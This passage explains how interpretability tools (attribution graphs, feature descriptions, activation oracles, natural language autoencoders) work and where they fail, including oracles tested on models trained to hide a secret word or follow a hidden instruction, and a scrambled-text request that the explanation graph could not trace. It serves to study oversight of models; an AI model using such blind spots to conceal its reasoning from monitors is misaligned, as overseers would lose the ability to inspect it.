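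Combining many graphs can give a broader explanation. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 harmful requests and ranked features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. Averages can hide differences between prompts, but this ranking is better evidence about refusals than any single graph.

The transcoder also has fixed weights between its features, which could in principle give a global explanation. But many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem with an adjusted weight:

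adjusted weight = raw weight × average of (source activation × target activation) / average target activation

If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight between them is 0. This removes many meaningless connections, but also some that matter. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the connection that prevents it gets an adjusted weight of 0. A connection that matters only on unusual text would also be removed if the sample contained no such text.

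Features can be narrower than their names suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, although many features seemed to promote that word. Two diagrams that each group several such features under the same label may therefore describe different sets of features.

### Descriptions that fit only some activations

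A feature description is a broader claim than a graph, because it should be true whenever the feature is active. Researchers usually write a description by collecting the texts that activate the feature most strongly and looking for a pattern.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a description of a neuron can be clear but wrong if it is based on only one collection of text. The study examined neurons in BERT, an early language model, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about people taking out documents and other objects.

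Two annotators looked at the top ten sentences for 25 neurons, and in 80% of cases both found a pattern. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The annotators found patterns about as often for random combinations of neurons (82%), but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron as a unit.

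The illusion mainly concerns differences between data sets, but it also matters for weaker activations. The activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each data set overlapped in only 38% of pairs of data sets. In the other pairs, every top sentence from one data set activated the neuron less than every top sentence from the other. Pooling the data sets and reading only the strongest examples would therefore often have hidden the pattern in the data set with weaker activations.

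Sparse autoencoders and transcoders give cleaner units than neurons, but they still have this problem. Ameisen and colleagues report that weak activations often mix several meanings. For example, one feature in their graph for Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Their displays therefore include texts with activations ranging from the strongest down towards zero.

The choice of examples can greatly affect a description's score. Suppose an internal feature with the description "high debt" is active in 1,000 passages. The 50 passages that activate it most strongly are all about high debt, but only 40% of the other 950 are.

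| How we score the description | Passages that fit |
|---|---|
| strongest 50 only | 100% |
| all 1,000, counted equally | 43% |
| all 1,000, weighted by activation (10 for the strongest 50, 1 for the rest) | 61% |

The weighted score makes sense if strong activations have more effect on the model. The unweighted score is better for someone who wants to know what to expect the next time the feature is active.

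Sampling the whole range still isn't enough if every example comes from texts that activate the feature. Ameisen and colleagues found this with addition, where they could test all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. They had described one feature as "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Every such sum ends in 5, so no active example could have exposed the mistake. The description fit 1,000 of the problems, but the feature responded to only 200.

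To catch this kind of error, a test needs texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. These texts would also reveal feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one would otherwise respond to. For example, the general feature might respond to every US city except New York and Los Angeles. The description "US cities" would fit all of its activations but wrongly predict that it responds to those two cities.

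Ameisen and colleagues also scored their features with a language model, and found that larger transcoders produced more interpretable features. But when they labelled features for their graphs, they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

### An unfamiliar name or an unfamiliar prompt

Language models have internal features that could serve as a novelty warning. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in Google's Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each internal feature, they then calculated

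separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was higher than any other feature's, so that it would work for every category. It responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", but not to "Michael Jordan" or "12 Angry Men".

This feature also affected the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it in the smaller Gemma model, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

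The signal measures whether the model can recall facts, which isn't quite the same as distance from the training data, because a name might appear there without the model having learned anything useful about it. To test novelty more directly, Ferrando and colleagues tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As the researchers had expected, features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often, though some titles might still have appeared in the training data.

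Recognizing a name can also lead a model to answer wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates "can't answer" features by default when asked a question, and that features for familiar names suppress them. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, although the model lacked the information to answer. Suppressing the familiar-name features eventually made it refuse to answer.

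An attribution graph could easily fail to show this, because by default it includes only active features, and the important event in the Karpathy case was the suppression of the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues could recognise the problem because they had already compared prompts with known and unknown names.

None of these signals indicates whether a prompt is unlike the text the explanation tool was trained on. A tool is trained on its own sample of text, about 16 billion tokens for the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it can fail on a prompt that the model handles well. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

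Error nodes are therefore a useful warning of novelty, like an image classifier's failure to find a familiar part. They also appear on ordinary prompts, so users need a way to tell how many are too many. Users could compare the error nodes' share of influence on a new prompt with their share on ordinary prompts, and convert the result to a conformal p-value. With the 260 prompts that Ameisen and colleagues used to evaluate their graphs, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/261, or about 0.004. But this test would miss cases where the tool reproduces the model's activations through a different mechanism.

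Tools sometimes work well on data they weren't trained on. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained on a base model, and the features they found also controlled refusals in the version later trained to chat. But Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in transcoders trained only on the kind of text used in a model's initial training. Both results make sense if the chat model inherits the ability to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but learns most of its refusal behaviour later.

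### Explainers that answer in words

Newer tools describe activations directly, without a dictionary of features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. They use about a million training examples, including questions about the model's instructions and exercises in predicting nearby words.

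Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had received extra training to change their behaviour or teach them new facts. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models, and the answers weren't in the models' input text.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| a secret word the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model |
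| a hidden instruction the model follows | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model |
| facts about invented people (open models) | about 14% | about 5% without oracle training |

These results are impressive for tools used so far outside their training data, and adding more varied training tasks usually improved the results. The low score for invented people may be partly due to the models themselves, which answered open questions about these people well but did little better than chance on yes/no questions.

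An oracle that finds the secret word 21% of the time gives about four wrong answers for every right one. Karvonen and colleagues note that it often answers even when its confidence is low, because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty. This is worse for novelty than an attribution graph full of error nodes, which mark what the graph doesn't explain, because the oracle's wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

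*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to add a warning, using the secret-word task. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. If the user can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works best. For free text, the best-calibrated measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed, and it needed only five known secret words for tuning. But agreement measures confidence rather than novelty, and an oracle could give the same wrong answer twenty times about unfamiliar activations.

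In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made four changes to training to address vague and made-up answers. They report that the oracles became substantially more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. They also warn that an oracle can do well on a test just by recovering the original text from the activations, without interpreting anything else.

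Another kind of explainer, the natural language autoencoder, learns without labelled answers. One network describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four of these autoencoders released by Anthropic. Given only a description, a separate language model could pick the true continuation of the original text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the original text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions.

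Both can be true because a description can contain useful clues among invented details. In one example from a retrained version, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave several wrong names, including "Kristopher Ellis". Some claims that the text doesn't support might also reflect something the model had inferred, since the test compares descriptions with the text, not with the model's internal computation.

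When Lek and colleagues trained such explainers themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. The training rewards any wording that helps the second network, whether or not it is true. It can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "left or right" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, as it was for all four. The best possible reconstruction error is

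2 − 2 × length of the average activation that fits the description

so it stays at 2. Lek and colleagues therefore reward descriptions for helping to remove noise from an activation, where ruling out "up" and "down" does help. This kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, but it still doesn't directly reward a description for being true.

These descriptions don't rank their claims either, but one could rank them by deleting each claim in turn and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In the original study of these explainers, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones. The ranking would show which claims the second network relied on, although the model itself might have relied on something else.
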